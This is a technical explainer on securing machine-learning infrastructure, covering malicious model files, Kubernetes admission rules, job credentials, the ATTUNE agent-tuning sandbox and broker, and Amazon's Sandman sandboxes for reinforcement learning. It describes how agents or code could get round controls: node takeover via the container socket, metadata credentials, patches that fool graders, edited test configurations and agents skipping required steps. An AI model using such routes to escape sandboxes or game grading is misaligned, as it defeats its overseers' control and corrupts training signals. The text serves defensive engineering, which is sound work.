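An allowlist is only as reliable as the software that applies it, and that software must process files an attacker may have prepared. PyTorch now states that the restricted mode of *torch.load* doesn't prevent denial-of-service attacks and that memory corruption may still be possible. Although this mode is on by default, PyTorch still warns users never to load data from an untrusted source.

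### Models as graphs of fixed operators

PyTorch's security policy (*SECURITY.md*) states that models are programs and recommends distributing weights and code separately. A stricter alternative is to replace the model's Python code with a graph, a list of mathematical operations and the connections between them. Tools for this include StableHLO, a set of operators for passing models from machine learning libraries to compilers; ONNX, a format for exchanging models between libraries; and PyTorch's own export function.

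According to PyTorch's *torch.export API Reference* (2025), a user exports a model by giving PyTorch the model and example inputs. PyTorch then traces the computation and records the tensor operations. The resulting graph uses a standard set of operators, contains almost no Python control flow, and includes the conditions that input shapes must meet for the graph to be valid. If PyTorch can't confirm one of these conditions, the export fails and the researcher has to revise the model or its stated shapes.

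A program can check such a graph much more thoroughly than it can check Python. For example, the graph for one layer of a network might have three operators, which multiply a 128 × 4,096 input by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, add a vector, and replace negative results with zero. A checker can compare the operators' names with an approved list that includes none for opening files or connections. From the array shapes, it can calculate that the multiplication takes about 4.3 billion arithmetic operations and that the output occupies about 2 megabytes. If the graph has no loops, each operator runs once, so the computation must end. StableHLO and ONNX also have loop operators, so a checker would have to require a maximum number of repetitions for each loop.

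With these checks, a service could support some work that Tinker can't. For example, it could let the billing researcher upload a graph that runs on a secret model's activations. The service would also have to limit the graph's output, because a graph made entirely of approved operators could still return the activations, or the weights if it had them as inputs. If the graph returned one four-byte number per conversation, a pass over her 50,000 conversations would release at most 200 kilobytes, and copying 16 gigabytes of weights would take at least 80,000 passes.

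The file that holds the graph needs the same care as any other model file. PyTorch's function for loading an exported program uses pickle internally, and the function's documentation warns against using it to load untrusted data. An operator who accepts graphs from users would need to require a data-only format or load the graphs in a sandbox.

### Custom operators and GPU kernels

PyTorch's export also allows custom operators that users define. In the graph, such an operator appears as a name with inputs and outputs. Its behaviour comes from separate code that someone has to install on the server, and checking the graph doesn't show what that code does. Cluster administrators can refuse custom operators, write trusted versions of the useful ones, or review each one users submit. Each choice takes time or rules out some research.

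Hand-written GPU kernels are the most common reason to want model files and research code that run as programs. Researchers write kernels because one program that combines several steps can be much faster than a series of standard operators. A kernel runs in thousands of parallel threads, each of which calculates the memory address it will read or write.

Suppose a GPU kernel doubles 1,000 numbers, using threads in groups of 256. It needs four groups, or 1,024 threads, so the last 24 must do nothing. If the author leaves out the check for this, those threads read and write memory beyond the end of the array. A kernel normally can't open a file or a network connection, but it can access its process's GPU memory, which in a training service may contain the base model's weights and other users' adapters.

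A checker can verify the address calculation in this example because thread number *i* uses element *i* and the length is known. Verification is harder when a kernel reads an address from a table that the program fills during training. The system can compare every address with the permitted range before using it, but this slows down a kernel that was written for speed. Without such comparisons, the operator would have to predict what an arbitrary program will do.

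### What no checker can decide

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that limits such predictions. If a property concerns what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether a script contains the word "socket". Those are easy to check, but the checks are also easy to evade.

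No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever open a network connection. Suppose one could. Any calculation that opens no connections itself can be put in a new program that performs the calculation and then opens one. The new program opens a connection exactly when the calculation finishes, so the checker could also tell whether any calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this. If one existed, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of the result.

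Following a program through every state until it stops or repeats a state is useless as a check in practice. It would work in principle because real computers have finite memory, but one gigabyte of memory has about 2^8,000,000,000 possible states.

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that correctly decides, for every program, whether it is harmless. It still allows a checker that refuses every program it can't prove harmless, including some harmless ones. An operator who wants a guarantee can therefore use such a checker, as well as the usual options of narrowing the language users write in or limiting what their programs can reach.

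PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, analyses the source code of a machine learning library to work out which functions the library's stored models need, and blocks all others during loading. In tests it stopped all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. PyTorch's restricted loader loaded 22% fewer of the harmless models. The sample came from libraries that define their own model classes, so it was probably harder than a typical selection.

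PickleBall sometimes refuses harmless models because its analysis of source code can miss functions that a model needs. Python programs can change the types and attributes of their objects while running, which makes the analysis imprecise and can also cause PickleBall to permit more functions than necessary. It also doesn't stop an attacker from combining permitted functions in a harmful way, although Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack.

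Scanners, which report suspicious files and leave the decision to a person, have the same trade-off. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. Fickling, which flags anything outside its allowlist, wrongly flagged more than 99% of the harmless models it scanned.

Their own scanner, DITTO, simulates the pickle machine and judges each import by how the file uses it. It missed none of 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged only 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. This is a large improvement, but it doesn't prove that files that pass are safe. Even if attackers didn't adapt, a scanner that misses about 3% of malicious models could still catch all 92. An attacker who can run the scanner can also keep changing a file until it passes.

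Conservative checking in effect limits researchers to a smaller language, and they have to learn what it excludes. This can work well for model files, since most only need to store numbers. It works much less well for research code, because new research often needs something the checker's author didn't expect.

An operator can run such code in a sandbox that blocks a network connection when the script tries to open it. This avoids having to predict whether the script will ever open one, which is impossible in general. The billing researcher could load the public model in a separate job that has a copy of her test questions but no company weights, credentials or network access, and take out only the model's answers. Unless it escaped the sandbox, malicious code in the model could read the test questions or falsify the answers, but it could not steal the company's model.

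## ATTUNE: checking each job before the cluster accepts it

The billing researcher's test of the public model is safe only if her job has no company weights, credentials or network access. A job's specification names the storage, accounts and devices it will use, so the cluster can check much of this before her code runs. Kubernetes and Slurm both support such checks. ATTUNE, an Amazon system in which AI agents search for faster training settings, adds a broker and several checks.

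### From a request to a running pod

A job on Kubernetes goes through five stages before it does any work:

1. Authentication. The control plane works out who sent the request, usually from a token or a certificate, and rejects the request if it can't.
2. Authorization. It checks whether that person may do what the request asks. The billing researcher may create pods in the `billing` namespace but not in another group's.
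3. Admission control. Programs called *admission controllers* read the specification and can change or reject it.
4. Placement. The control plane stores the accepted specification, and the scheduler finds a node with eight free GPUs for each of her two pods.
5. Start. Software on each node fetches the image, attaches the storage and starts the container.

A Kubernetes cluster can have several authorization modules and several admission controllers. A request passes authorization if any module permits it, so adding a module can only widen access. Adding an admission controller can only narrow access, because any controller can reject a request.

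Most clusters use roles to set permissions. A *role* lists actions and the kinds of object they apply to, such as "create pods", and a *role binding* gives the role to a user within one namespace. Kubernetes keeps no accounts for people, so a binding refers only to a username. If a new employee gets the username of someone who has left, she also gets any of that person's permissions that nobody removed.

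A user who can create pods in a namespace can run them as any of its service accounts and mount any of its *secrets*, the objects in which Kubernetes stores passwords and keys. Even if the researcher has no permission to read secrets, she can create a pod that mounts the billing database's password as a file and prints it. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* therefore treats boundaries inside a namespace as weak and recommends separate namespaces for different levels of trust. Her test of the public model should run in a namespace that holds no company secrets.

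Admission control first runs the controllers that change specifications, then those that only check them, so the checks apply to the final version. Some changes are just conveniences. For example, NVIDIA's rented clusters used to add fast networking and large memory pages to certain training pods that requested a whole node's GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, researchers now have to request these themselves. Admission controllers can't block requests that only read objects, according to Kubernetes, so role permissions alone have to block them.

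Quotas are also an admission check. Kyverno's *Kubernetes Admission Controllers* explains that the ResourceQuota controller blocks a request that would take a namespace past its limit. Suppose the billing group may hold 32 GPUs and already has 20 in use. The researcher's first pod brings the total to 28, but the second would bring it to 36, so the controller refuses it. The first pod could then hold eight GPUs while it waits for the second, which can't start. Operators of training clusters usually add a queueing system that starts either the whole job or none of it.

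Operators can easily miss a gap in the last stage. Nodes keep copies of the images they have fetched, and by default any pod placed on a node can use a private image already stored there by naming it, without showing a credential. The AlwaysPullImages controller closes this gap by making the node check credentials every time, but it is off by default.

### The features that DGX Cloud blocks

Version 1.3 of DGX Cloud Create, NVIDIA's rented service, blocks eight Kubernetes features. The table gives NVIDIA's complete list and what each feature could let a user do.

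| Blocked feature | What it could allow |
|---|---|
| Privileged containers | Use the host's devices and bypass the container's isolation |
| Privilege escalation | Gain more rights after the container starts, for example through a program that runs as the administrator |
| HostPath mounts | Read or change the node's own files, including other containers' data |
| Host networking | Share the node's network address, watch its traffic and contact services meant only for the node |
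| Access to the container runtime's socket | Order the node to start any other container |
| Access to sysctl | Change kernel settings, some of which affect every job on the node |
| Custom SELinux options | Choose a weaker label in SELinux, a Linux system that restricts what processes can access |
| Changes to ClusterRoleBindings | Give a user permissions across the whole cluster |

According to NVIDIA's *user identity in containers*, the company's Run:ai scheduling software always sets `privileged` to false by policy. Access to the socket gives a container as much power as privileged mode, although the socket looks like an ordinary file. A container that can write to the socket can make the node start a second container that runs as administrator and has all the host's files mounted. *Lesson in Kubelings*, a Kubernetes tutorial from iximiuz Labs, describes the socket mount by itself as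 a takeover of the whole node. A pod normally gets the socket through a HostPath mount, so two of NVIDIA's rules cover the same attack.

Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* defines three ready-made sets of such rules, called profiles. Privileged has no restrictions, Baseline blocks known ways to gain extra rights, and Restricted adds further requirements, such as running as an ordinary user. An administrator chooses a profile for each namespace by labeling the namespace, and a built-in admission controller enforces it.

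The rules work only if users can't get the same access by another route, and the Kubernetes documentation describes several. A *PersistentVolume* is an object that describes a piece of storage, which can be a directory on a node. If the researcher can create one, her pod's specification only has to mention a claim on that storage, so a check for HostPath in the pod won't catch it. If she can edit the namespace's labels, she may be able to select a weaker profile. The `nodes/proxy` permission lets its holder run commands in every pod on a node without passing through admission control or appearing in the cluster's audit log. The `get` action is enough, so an administrator who means to grant only read access also lets the user run commands in other people's jobs.

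NVIDIA gives each customer a dedicated cluster, according to NVIDIA's *Product Overview*, and manages some of its namespaces itself. The rules therefore mainly protect NVIDIA's part of the cluster from the customer's jobs, and the customer's teams from one another. They also limit profiling tools, and NVIDIA warns that some of its own AI software packages may not work under these rules.

The service has since dropped the Create name and changed who sets the rules. In the current release, the customer's administrators receive `cluster-admin`, the role with full control of a cluster, and the customer is responsible for its own configuration. NVIDIA still states in its overview that customers can't install components that need cluster-wide privileges, which is inconsistent with this. An administrator with full control could normally remove an admission rule, so the rule now restricts only the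 customer's researchers.

### Slurm's equivalents

Slurm also checks a request before it schedules the job. It identifies the user, applies the limits on her account, and can pass the request to a *job submission plugin*, often a short script written by the cluster's administrators. For example, the plugin can reject a job that has no time limit or move a short test to a group of test nodes.

Once a job starts, Slurm can limit the processors, memory and devices it uses through *control groups*, a feature of the Linux kernel. If a job requests two of a node's eight GPUs and device limits are on, the kernel blocks it from opening the other six. Without device limits, Slurm only sets a variable that names the two GPUs, and the program can change it. The kernel enforces control group limits throughout the run, whatever the program does, while the submission plugin finishes its work before the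 program starts.

### A credential for one job

The billing job's data is in an object store, which has its own permissions. If the job uses the researcher's personal key, it can read everything she can read, and anyone who steals the key can use it long after the job has finished. A *job-scoped credential* gives access only to the files one job needs and expires when the job ends.

*Limiting Access for a Training Job*, a guide from the object storage company Tigris Data, contains a sample policy of this kind. The job may read a Wikipedia dataset and a collection of base models. It may also save its results in a bucket (a named storage area) for fine-tuned models, but only between 01:00 and 04:00 UTC and from one network address.

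The policy permits more than the guide's description suggests. The time and address conditions apply only to the output bucket, so someone who stole the key could read the dataset and the base models from anywhere until the company replaced the key, which the guide recommends doing after the run. The guide also calls the output bucket write-only, but the policy lets the job read and write every fine-tuned model stored there, so the job could copy or overwrite other jobs' results. The job may also change who can access a stored object, which a malicious script might use to make its output public.

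A tighter policy for the billing job would look like this, with everything else refused:

| Action | Location | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| Read | the one base model she is fine-tuning | while the job runs |
| Read | `billing-conversations/` | while the job runs |
| Write and read back | `finetuned/billing-run-17/` | while the job runs |

The job needs to read its own output directory so it can load its last checkpoint if a node fails. It has no permission to change access settings or list other directories.

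The expiry time is harder to set, because nobody knows exactly when a queued job will run. Suppose the researcher chooses the guide's three-hour window for a two-hour job that saves a checkpoint every half hour. The job waits in the queue until 02:30. It saves at 03:00 and 03:30, but the store refuses the checkpoints at 04:00 and 04:30, so she loses the last hour of training. If she requests a much longer window to be safe, a stolen key also works for longer. Tigris Data suggests letting the scheduler set the conditions for each job. The scheduler could then issue a short-lived credential when the job starts, renew it during the run and stop renewing it at the end.

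Clusters often send all outgoing traffic through one shared address, and every job on such a cluster satisfies a condition that checks for that address.

Even the tighter policy can't stop the script from copying the conversations into `finetuned/billing-run-17/`. The script has permission to read the conversations and write to that directory, and the store has no rule for what a checkpoint should contain. The operator still has to decide who may read the output directory.

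### What ATTUNE's agents do

An agent that launches dozens of jobs overnight needs software to check each one, because it can't agree on every specification with an administrator first, as a person can. *ATTUNE*, from October 2026, describes agents that tune training *recipes*, the settings that determine how a job divides a model among GPUs, what it keeps in memory and which kernels it uses. An agent runs a short benchmark, works out what is slowing the benchmark down, changes a setting and tries again. Each *campaign* tunes one model on one cluster with a fixed budget of GPU-hours. On three models that Amazon trains for its advertising business, the agents' recipes were on average 1.7 times as fast as those written by Amazon's experts.

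The agent has a shell and can change any setting in the training software that a check doesn't forbid. Amazon tested how much this freedom helped by restricting the agent to 11 settings from an earlier tuner called OptiCo. On GLM-4.7-Flash, the average speed gain fell from 88.0% to 18.1%, because the most useful change wasn't among the 11. On Nemotron-3-Nano, it fell only from 49.4% to 48.6%. A restricted interface can therefore eliminate most of the speed gain or almost none of it, and the operator may not know which until someone has tried the wider one.

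### The sandbox and the broker

In the main evaluation, each campaign ran in a new sandbox with these contents:

- the written instructions and scripts that guide the search
- the campaign's own directory
- the rules for checking whether a changed recipe still trains the model correctly
- the model's checkpoint
- the training data

The agent could write only to the campaign's directory. Read-only access to the rest protects the checkpoint and the rules from changes, but an agent could still have copied the checkpoint into its own directory. That risk mattered little here because the weights were already public. The sandbox also needs a route to the server that runs the agent's language model, Claude Opus 4.8, because the model has to receive whatever the agent reads.

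The sandbox could reach the cluster only through the broker, which accepted only that campaign's jobs. If the agent asked to stop another campaign's job, the broker would refuse, even if both jobs were in the same namespace. Ordinary role permissions can't easily make this distinction, because permission to delete pods in a namespace normally covers all of them. A broker can also be the only holder of the cluster's credential, so the agent has none to steal or misuse.

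The broker checked each job specification, added fixes to the training software that every campaign needed, and logged every request. *ATTUNE* doesn't list which fields the broker checked. Such a broker is part of the trusted computing base because it needs permission to run every campaign's jobs. If an agent tricked it into confusing one campaign with another, the broker would use its own access on the agent's behalf.

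Launch scripts limited the jobs further. To try a new recipe, a script copied the original job and changed only the settings under test and environment variables on an allowlist. It refused to run the same recipe twice, so the agent had to diagnose a failure before trying again.

The scripts also enforced ATTUNE's limit on the total GPU-hours each campaign could use. A Kubernetes quota usually limits only how many GPUs a group can hold at one time, so an agent could stay within it and keep those GPUs busy for a month. Each campaign's budget was about 30 times the GPU-hours needed for one benchmark run, or 530 GPU-hours for the model MiniMax-M2. A job started only if its expected use fit within the remaining budget. Jobs could still use more than expected, and one of the comparison campaigns on MiniMax-M2 ended at 535.7 GPU-hours.

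### Checking what a setting will do

ATTUNE's *configuration check* goes further than the usual admission rules by trying to predict whether a new setting will change what the model learns. It uses the program's final values, because one option can silently change another. For example, `--grad-reduce-in-bf16`, which looks like a communication setting, also makes the program add up gradients with less precision. The check rejects changes to any of 182 arguments known to affect training, as well as settings that trigger known bugs. The agent can't edit this list.

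A job can still run with settings that the check doesn't recognise. A *loss check* then compares its loss at the first training step with that of the original recipe. If the original loss was 2.00, the new one must be between 1.90 and 2.10. Both runs start with the same weights and data, so a harmless change should have very little effect on the loss.

Amazon tested the two checks on runs whose correct result it knew:

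| Type of run | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate recipes | 460 | all passed |
| Faulty settings | 29 | configuration check refused all |
| Code faults that affect the model's predictions | 5 | loss check rejected all |
| Other code faults, mostly in how the weights update | 9 | all passed |

The nine missed faults show how a short trial run can mislead. In one of them, some GPUs failed to combine part of their gradients. The program calculates the first loss before it changes any weights, so that loss was identical to a correct run's. Comparing later losses didn't help, because they soon differ even between two runs of the same recipe.

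Amazon designed the checks to let unknown settings through so that they wouldn't reject good recipes. This is sensible for an agent that changes settings, not code, to make training faster. A check against a malicious user would have to refuse anything it didn't recognise, as the conservative checkers for model files do, and would lose some of the speed gains.

Limits also have to be enforced outside the agent to be reliable. Under ATTUNE's written instructions, when a layout ran out of memory, the agent was supposed to turn on the memory-saving settings and test the layout again before rejecting it. In three campaigns on GLM-4.5, only one agent did this with the layout that turned out best. It achieved a gain of 54.7%, while the others reached 22.4% and 24.7%. Nothing suggests that the agents were trying to evade the rule. Amazon now plans to enforce the most important search rules in software,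 as it already does with the budget.

### The audit and the files in the training image

Amazon audited 36 evaluation campaigns and reports that the sandbox and broker refused every request a campaign made for files or cluster objects that weren't its own. *ATTUNE* doesn't report how many of these requests agents made.

The audit also records that the broker did not stop agents from reading recipe files for the models in the evaluation. An agent could run commands in its own campaign's pod, which contained the full training image, including ten of these files. An agent that opened one could have copied settings from it instead of finding them, which would have made the comparison between tuners unfair. The broker's ownership rule allowed such requests because they concerned the agent's own pod. According to the audit, no tuner opened any of the ten files.

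Amazon couldn't forbid commands in the pod, because the agent used them to read the training software's source code, and its instructions required it to read how a setting worked before changing it. Blocking the ten file names in commands would be weak protection, since a shell command can refer to a file in many ways. Deleting the files from the image would have been simpler and more reliable, if the training software didn't need them.

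The clean result is encouraging, but the evidence is fairly limited. Half of the 36 campaigns used random search or Bayesian optimization, which choose values from a list and would not look for files. The other 18 used language model agents, 12 with ATTUNE and six with OptiCo, and all ran on the same language model. If such an agent had a 10% chance of opening one of the files in any campaign, 18 independent campaigns would still show no cases about 15% of the time. Another four campaigns, on NVIDIA's benchmark recipes, had web access and ran without the sandbox or the broker.

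The audit therefore supports the claim that these agents stayed within the rules on this task. It provides much less evidence about an agent that is looking for a way around the restrictions, or about a cluster where the files in the image are secret.

### One specification, two programs

The billing researcher could submit the same specification for two different programs. The specification requests 16 GPUs, an approved image, the base model, the customer conversations and one output directory, and its command is `python /work/train.py`. One version of `train.py` fine-tunes the model. Another trains for ten minutes, copies the conversations into the output directory and uses the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency for the rest of the night. Both versions satisfy the quota and every rule on NVIDIA's list, and use the job's credential as its policy allows.

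If the script is on shared storage, she can even edit it after the cluster has accepted the job. An image can also change if the specification names it by a tag such as `v1`, because the image's owner can later attach that tag to different contents. Naming the image by its *digest*, a fingerprint calculated from the contents, prevents this. But a script in a fixed image can still download new code when it starts, as the billing job does when it installs its two packages.

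Some information in a specification is only a claim by the user. Kubernetes can send the names of a job's images to an outside service for approval, along with notes that the user has attached. Kubernetes' documentation suggests using such a note to request an emergency exception, with a ticket number as evidence, but Kubernetes doesn't verify the ticket, so the service has to look it up. The operator must also choose what happens when the service is down, and Kubernetes' sample configuration lets the images through. Labels can also mislead, since a pod can be labeled as having network restrictions that nothing enforces.

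Admission control is most useful for jobs that don't need the access in question, such as the test of the public model. The fine-tuning job needs the weights and the conversations, so restricting what it does with them requires limits that apply while it runs.

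## Sandman: running model-written code on Amazon's shared cluster

During reinforcement learning, models issue too many commands for anyone to review, so an operator has to limit what the commands can do while they run. Amazon's service for this, Sandman, creates its sandboxes as pods on a Kubernetes cluster that also runs other people's work. From 3 to 17 October 2026, according to Yan and colleagues, it created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training runs, or about 26,000 per run. It later ran as many as 11,858 sandboxes at once, but these had only a tenth of a processor each and ran without Sandman's network rules.

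Amazon had first used a managed code-execution service, which offered one size of sandbox, accepted no custom images and by default allowed 1,000 sessions at a time. One group of runs later needed up to 1,728. Ordinary pods removed these restrictions, but they put model-written code on the same machines as other workloads.

### One task, from request to deletion

The 122 runs trained a public model on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Each task has an issue (usually a bug report), the repository as it was before the fix, an image with the software it needs, and tests. One attempt goes like this:

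1. An agent worker asks for a sandbox. Sandman's *provider*, a library inside the training job, requests a pod with the task's image, usually with two processors and 8 GiB of memory.
2. Sandman adds a small program called `execd` to the pod, which receives commands over the network and runs them. The worker can use the pod once `execd` has answered a health check.
3. The model proposes a command, and the worker sends it to `execd`. The same shell stays open throughout the attempt, so edited files and background processes are still there for the next command.
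4. When the model stops, the trainer extracts its patch and grades it in a second pod, which the provider creates from the same image.
5. The provider deletes both pods.

In sampled attempts from two groups of runs, sandboxes were idle 74–91% of the time, waiting for the model's next action with their processors and memory still reserved. Yet Yan and colleagues estimate that sandboxes cost only 1.7–4.0% as much as the GPUs in three of the four groups, so there is little financial reason to pack them more tightly.

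### Why grading uses a second sandbox

An agent with full control of its sandbox can change more than the repository. It can replace a Python package, edit the testing tool or leave a process running. Any of these changes could affect the test results if the tests ran in the same sandbox, but a new sandbox receives only the patch.

Yan and colleagues measured this risk when they tried reusing grading sandboxes to save time. They planted leftovers in some of the sandboxes and then graded real patches. When they used only Git commands to reset the repository between gradings, 64 of 787 results were wrong. When they added a check that compared files, packages and processes with a recorded baseline, none were wrong. Sandman can now reuse a grading sandbox up to eight times with this check, but by default it creates a new one each time.

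A new sandbox doesn't separate the tests from the model's code, because the tests have to run the patch. A patch could, for example, recognise that a test is calling it and return the expected answer without fixing the bug. The graders in the 122 runs still accepted changes to test-configuration files. Yan and colleagues later looked for such changes in 72,496 different patches from about half the runs. They found ten among the attempts that had earned a reward, and none had altered the verdict.

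### The container and its root user

Each sandbox is an ordinary container without privileged mode, but the model's commands run inside it as *root* (the administrator account) and use the same kernel as every other pod on the node.

Sandman lacks three common protections. It sets no *seccomp* profile, which would restrict the requests a program can make to the kernel. It doesn't use a *user namespace*, which would make root in the container an unprivileged user on the host. It also leaves the container's system files writable. These gaps don't give the model access to the host by themselves, but they would give its code more ways to exploit a kernel flaw and let it do more after escaping.

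Running as root is convenient because agents often install software, and tests can depend on which user runs them.

### Outbound traffic

Sandman's *outbound guard* is a set of rules inside the pod that blocks all outgoing traffic except replies and connections within the pod. The worker can contact `execd` and get an answer, but the sandbox can't start a connection to anything outside the pod. The rules also block DNS lookups, so the model can't send data out in the names it looks up.

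The model's code can't remove the rules even though it runs as root. Linux divides root's powers into separate *capabilities*, and changing network rules requires one called `NET_ADMIN`. Sandman gives this capability to two setup containers, which install the rules and exit before `execd` starts. The main container doesn't have it. If setup fails, the pod stays closed.

The usual alternative is a Kubernetes network policy, which has a timing problem that Sandman's method avoids. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a pod created before the network plugin has processed a new policy may start unprotected, and the control plane doesn't report when processing is complete. Also, a policy that denies all traffic is only guaranteed to block TCP, UDP and SCTP connections.

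A policy for a whole namespace has the advantage of applying to every pod there, while Sandman's guard protects only the pods in which someone installs it. Amazon's standard settings for coding tasks turn the guard on, but other kinds of job can run without it. An operator could use both methods, but a cluster administrator would have to add the network policy because Sandman's own account has no permission to create one.

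### Inbound traffic and tokens

Blocking a sandbox's outgoing connections doesn't stop other pods from contacting it. `execd` runs whatever command it receives, so anyone who can send it commands controls the sandbox. Sandman now gives each sandbox its own token and requires that token for every call except health checks. An *inbound guard* also allows only the training job's pods and the node to access `execd`.

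Each protection can block attacks that get past the other. A pod on the host's network could pass the inbound guard, but it still wouldn't have the token. A stolen token works for only one sandbox, and only from a permitted address.

Sandman keeps no log of these requests, so although its protections can stop an intruder, they can't help anyone find out whether an earlier one got in.

### Cluster credentials and the metadata service

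Sandbox pods have no token for the Kubernetes control plane, but the training job has a credential for it because the provider has to create and delete pods. Anyone who took over the training job could therefore read the namespace's secrets by creating their own pods.

A pod on Amazon's cloud can get a different credential from the *instance metadata service*, which gives each rented machine information about itself. AWS's *Restrict the use of host networking and block access to instance metadata* explains that the service also provides temporary credentials for the machine's own role. A Kubernetes node needs that role to attach network interfaces and look up information about its cluster. Pods on the node rarely need the same permissions, but they can get the role's credentials unless their access to the service is restricted.

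AWS recommends either a network policy or a *hop limit* of 1, which lets the instance metadata service's response reach the node but not a pod that has its own network. But a limit of 1 is incompatible with containerized applications that need the service, according to AWS's *Amazon EKS now supports EC2 Instance Metadata Service v2* (2020).

The outbound guard blocks the metadata service completely, but pods without the guard are still exposed because the hop limit on Amazon's cluster is still 2. Yan and colleagues confirmed that these pods could obtain a session token for the service, and deliberately didn't try to get credentials with it.

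### Two checks on running sandboxes

Many of these protections are recent, and two tests on live pods helped to bring them about.

In one test, an unrelated pod ran commands in sandboxes that already had the outbound guard. `execd` didn't yet require a token. A pod that did this to a grading sandbox could change the sandbox's files and therefore the reward. Amazon then added the token and the inbound guard, and when the test was repeated, an unrelated pod could no longer get in.

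The 122 training runs took place in four groups, which Yan and colleagues call campaigns A to D, all on versions without these protections:

| Protection | A and B (48 runs) | C and D (74 runs) | Coding tasks now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound guard | no | yes | yes |
| Inbound guard and token | no | no | yes |
| Check of network access before grading | no | no | yes |

In campaigns A and B, Sandman did not prevent a model's command in one sandbox from contacting `execd` in another. In C and D, the outbound guard blocked this, but pods from other workloads could still connect to the sandboxes. Yan and colleagues saw no sign that anyone had used this access, but they didn't audit for it, and without request logs an audit could hardly have been conclusive.

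The other test covered six pods labeled as denied egress by Sandman. All six reached the internet. A Kubernetes label is a name and a value attached to an object, and it has no effect unless a program acts on it. Installing the guard required a patched version of the provider that campaigns C and D had used. The version that created these six pods applied the label but not the rules.

Another 2,540 pods in the same namespace had the same label, and all of them did have the guard, so someone who inspected a few dozen at random would probably have concluded that the label was reliable. The six pods were checking whether tasks give correct results under the job's settings, and the error could also have made those checks wrong. A task that needs the internet would have passed and then failed during training in properly guarded sandboxes.

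The provider now applies the label only if it also installs the rules. Before each grading, a small probe inside the pod tests whether outbound connections work and compares the result with what the job declared. This test is much better evidence than a label because it doesn't depend on knowing which version of which program was supposed to install the rules.

### The time the guards take

In tests that created one sandbox at a time, the median creation time was 2.2 seconds without the two network guards and 3.7 seconds with them. The relative difference was smaller when sandboxes were created in bulk. Sandman took 315 seconds to deliver 10,000 guarded sandboxes, compared with 237–282 seconds in three unguarded runs at the same creation rate.

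An extra second and a half matters little to training. In the runs that Yan and colleagues traced, waiting for rollout sandboxes took at most 0.9% of the time per training step, and waiting for new grading sandboxes took 4.5–6.8%. Much of the delay doesn't slow training because other attempts continue while one waits. The guards' effect on test results is a more serious problem.

### How a blocked network changes a verdict

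Suppose a task is to fix a library that downloads web pages, and one of its official tests fetches a real page. In a sandbox with no outbound access, that test fails no matter what code the model wrote.

Yan and colleagues measured how often the runtime environment changes a task's verdict by grading the *reference patch*, the known correct fix that should pass, for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They varied eight settings, including network access, processors, memory and time zone, and graded every patch twice in each of 16 combinations. The verdict depended on the settings for 15 tasks. Denied outbound traffic changed 11 of them, and processor limits changed the other four. In SWE-Gym, a larger collection of similar tasks, the settings affected 115 of 2,401 verdicts.

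These errors can affect training as well as scores. Amazon's runs used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts each task several times, here eight, and learns from how the attempts compare. In its standard form, an attempt with reward r has the advantage

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the eight rewards. If four patches are correct and the grading is right, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Correct patches get +1 and wrong ones −1.

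If the blocked network makes all eight fail, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from the task. That wastes computing time but does no other harm. The outcome is worse if only some grading sandboxes enforce the rule. If two of the four correct patches go to sandboxes where the network works and two go to sandboxes where it doesn't, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The first two get about +1.7, while the other two get −0.6, the same as the wrong patches. So a label that is only sometimes accurate can train a model against correct work. Amazon's campaigns avoided this damage because none of them trained on the 15 affected tasks.

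### The effect on benchmark scores

Failing 11 tasks that it would otherwise solve lowers a model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 2.2 percentage points. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that single runs of the same system on this benchmark differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so the effect of having no network access could easily be mistaken for chance variation. Averaging several runs reduces chance variation, but it doesn't help with tests that need the network, because they fail every time.

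Resource limits have a similar effect. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports tests of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. The score was 6 percentage points higher with unlimited resources than when the cluster stopped any container that exceeded the benchmark's recommended allocation. Giving containers up to three times that allocation mainly prevented crashes and left the score about the same. With more than that, the model solved tasks it couldn't solve before, for example by installing large packages or running tests that needed a lot of memory. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

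Sandman uses the stricter kind of limit, in which the guaranteed amount and the maximum are equal. This makes one sandbox's use of a node predictable for everyone else. It can also make correct code fail. 22 SWE-Gym tasks that involve the data library modin ran out of memory at 8 GiB and passed at 16 GiB.

Leaving the network open would distort scores in the other direction. Tasks of this kind come from public projects, so the real fix is often online, and a model that looks it up may get full marks for a bug it can't repair. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) found that none of the benchmarks it surveyed enforced isolation at the network level, although two tried to keep agents offline by restricting their workflow.

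The answer may also be in the sandbox already. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes another training system for coding agents, which hides the repository's history while the agent works and restores it for tests that need it. At the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, agents build the task environments on the same infrastructure that later runs the training, and *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) warns that information can leak from the first stage to the second. For instance, an agent that tried out a fix while building an environment could leave a copy behind.

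### Making tests work offline

LEGO-RL packs the software its tests depend on into each task's image, so most tests don't need the network. This is probably the best solution when someone has time to prepare the images, and it also protects the results if a package server changes or disappears.

Amazon instead checks each task before training. Under the job's own network and resource settings, the reference patch must pass and an empty patch must fail. The check takes 0.06–0.14 pod-hours per task. Two tasks failed it because their official tests accepted the empty patch, so a model could have earned a reward without fixing anything. Yan and colleagues regraded the successes that campaign D recorded on those two tasks with better tests and found that between 19% and 23% were wrong.

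Removing tasks changes what the model trains on or what a benchmark measures. The research organisation Epoch AI points out that OpenAI evaluated its models o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of infrastructure difficulties. A score on 477 problems isn't quite comparable with one on 500, particularly if the missing ones are harder or easier than average.

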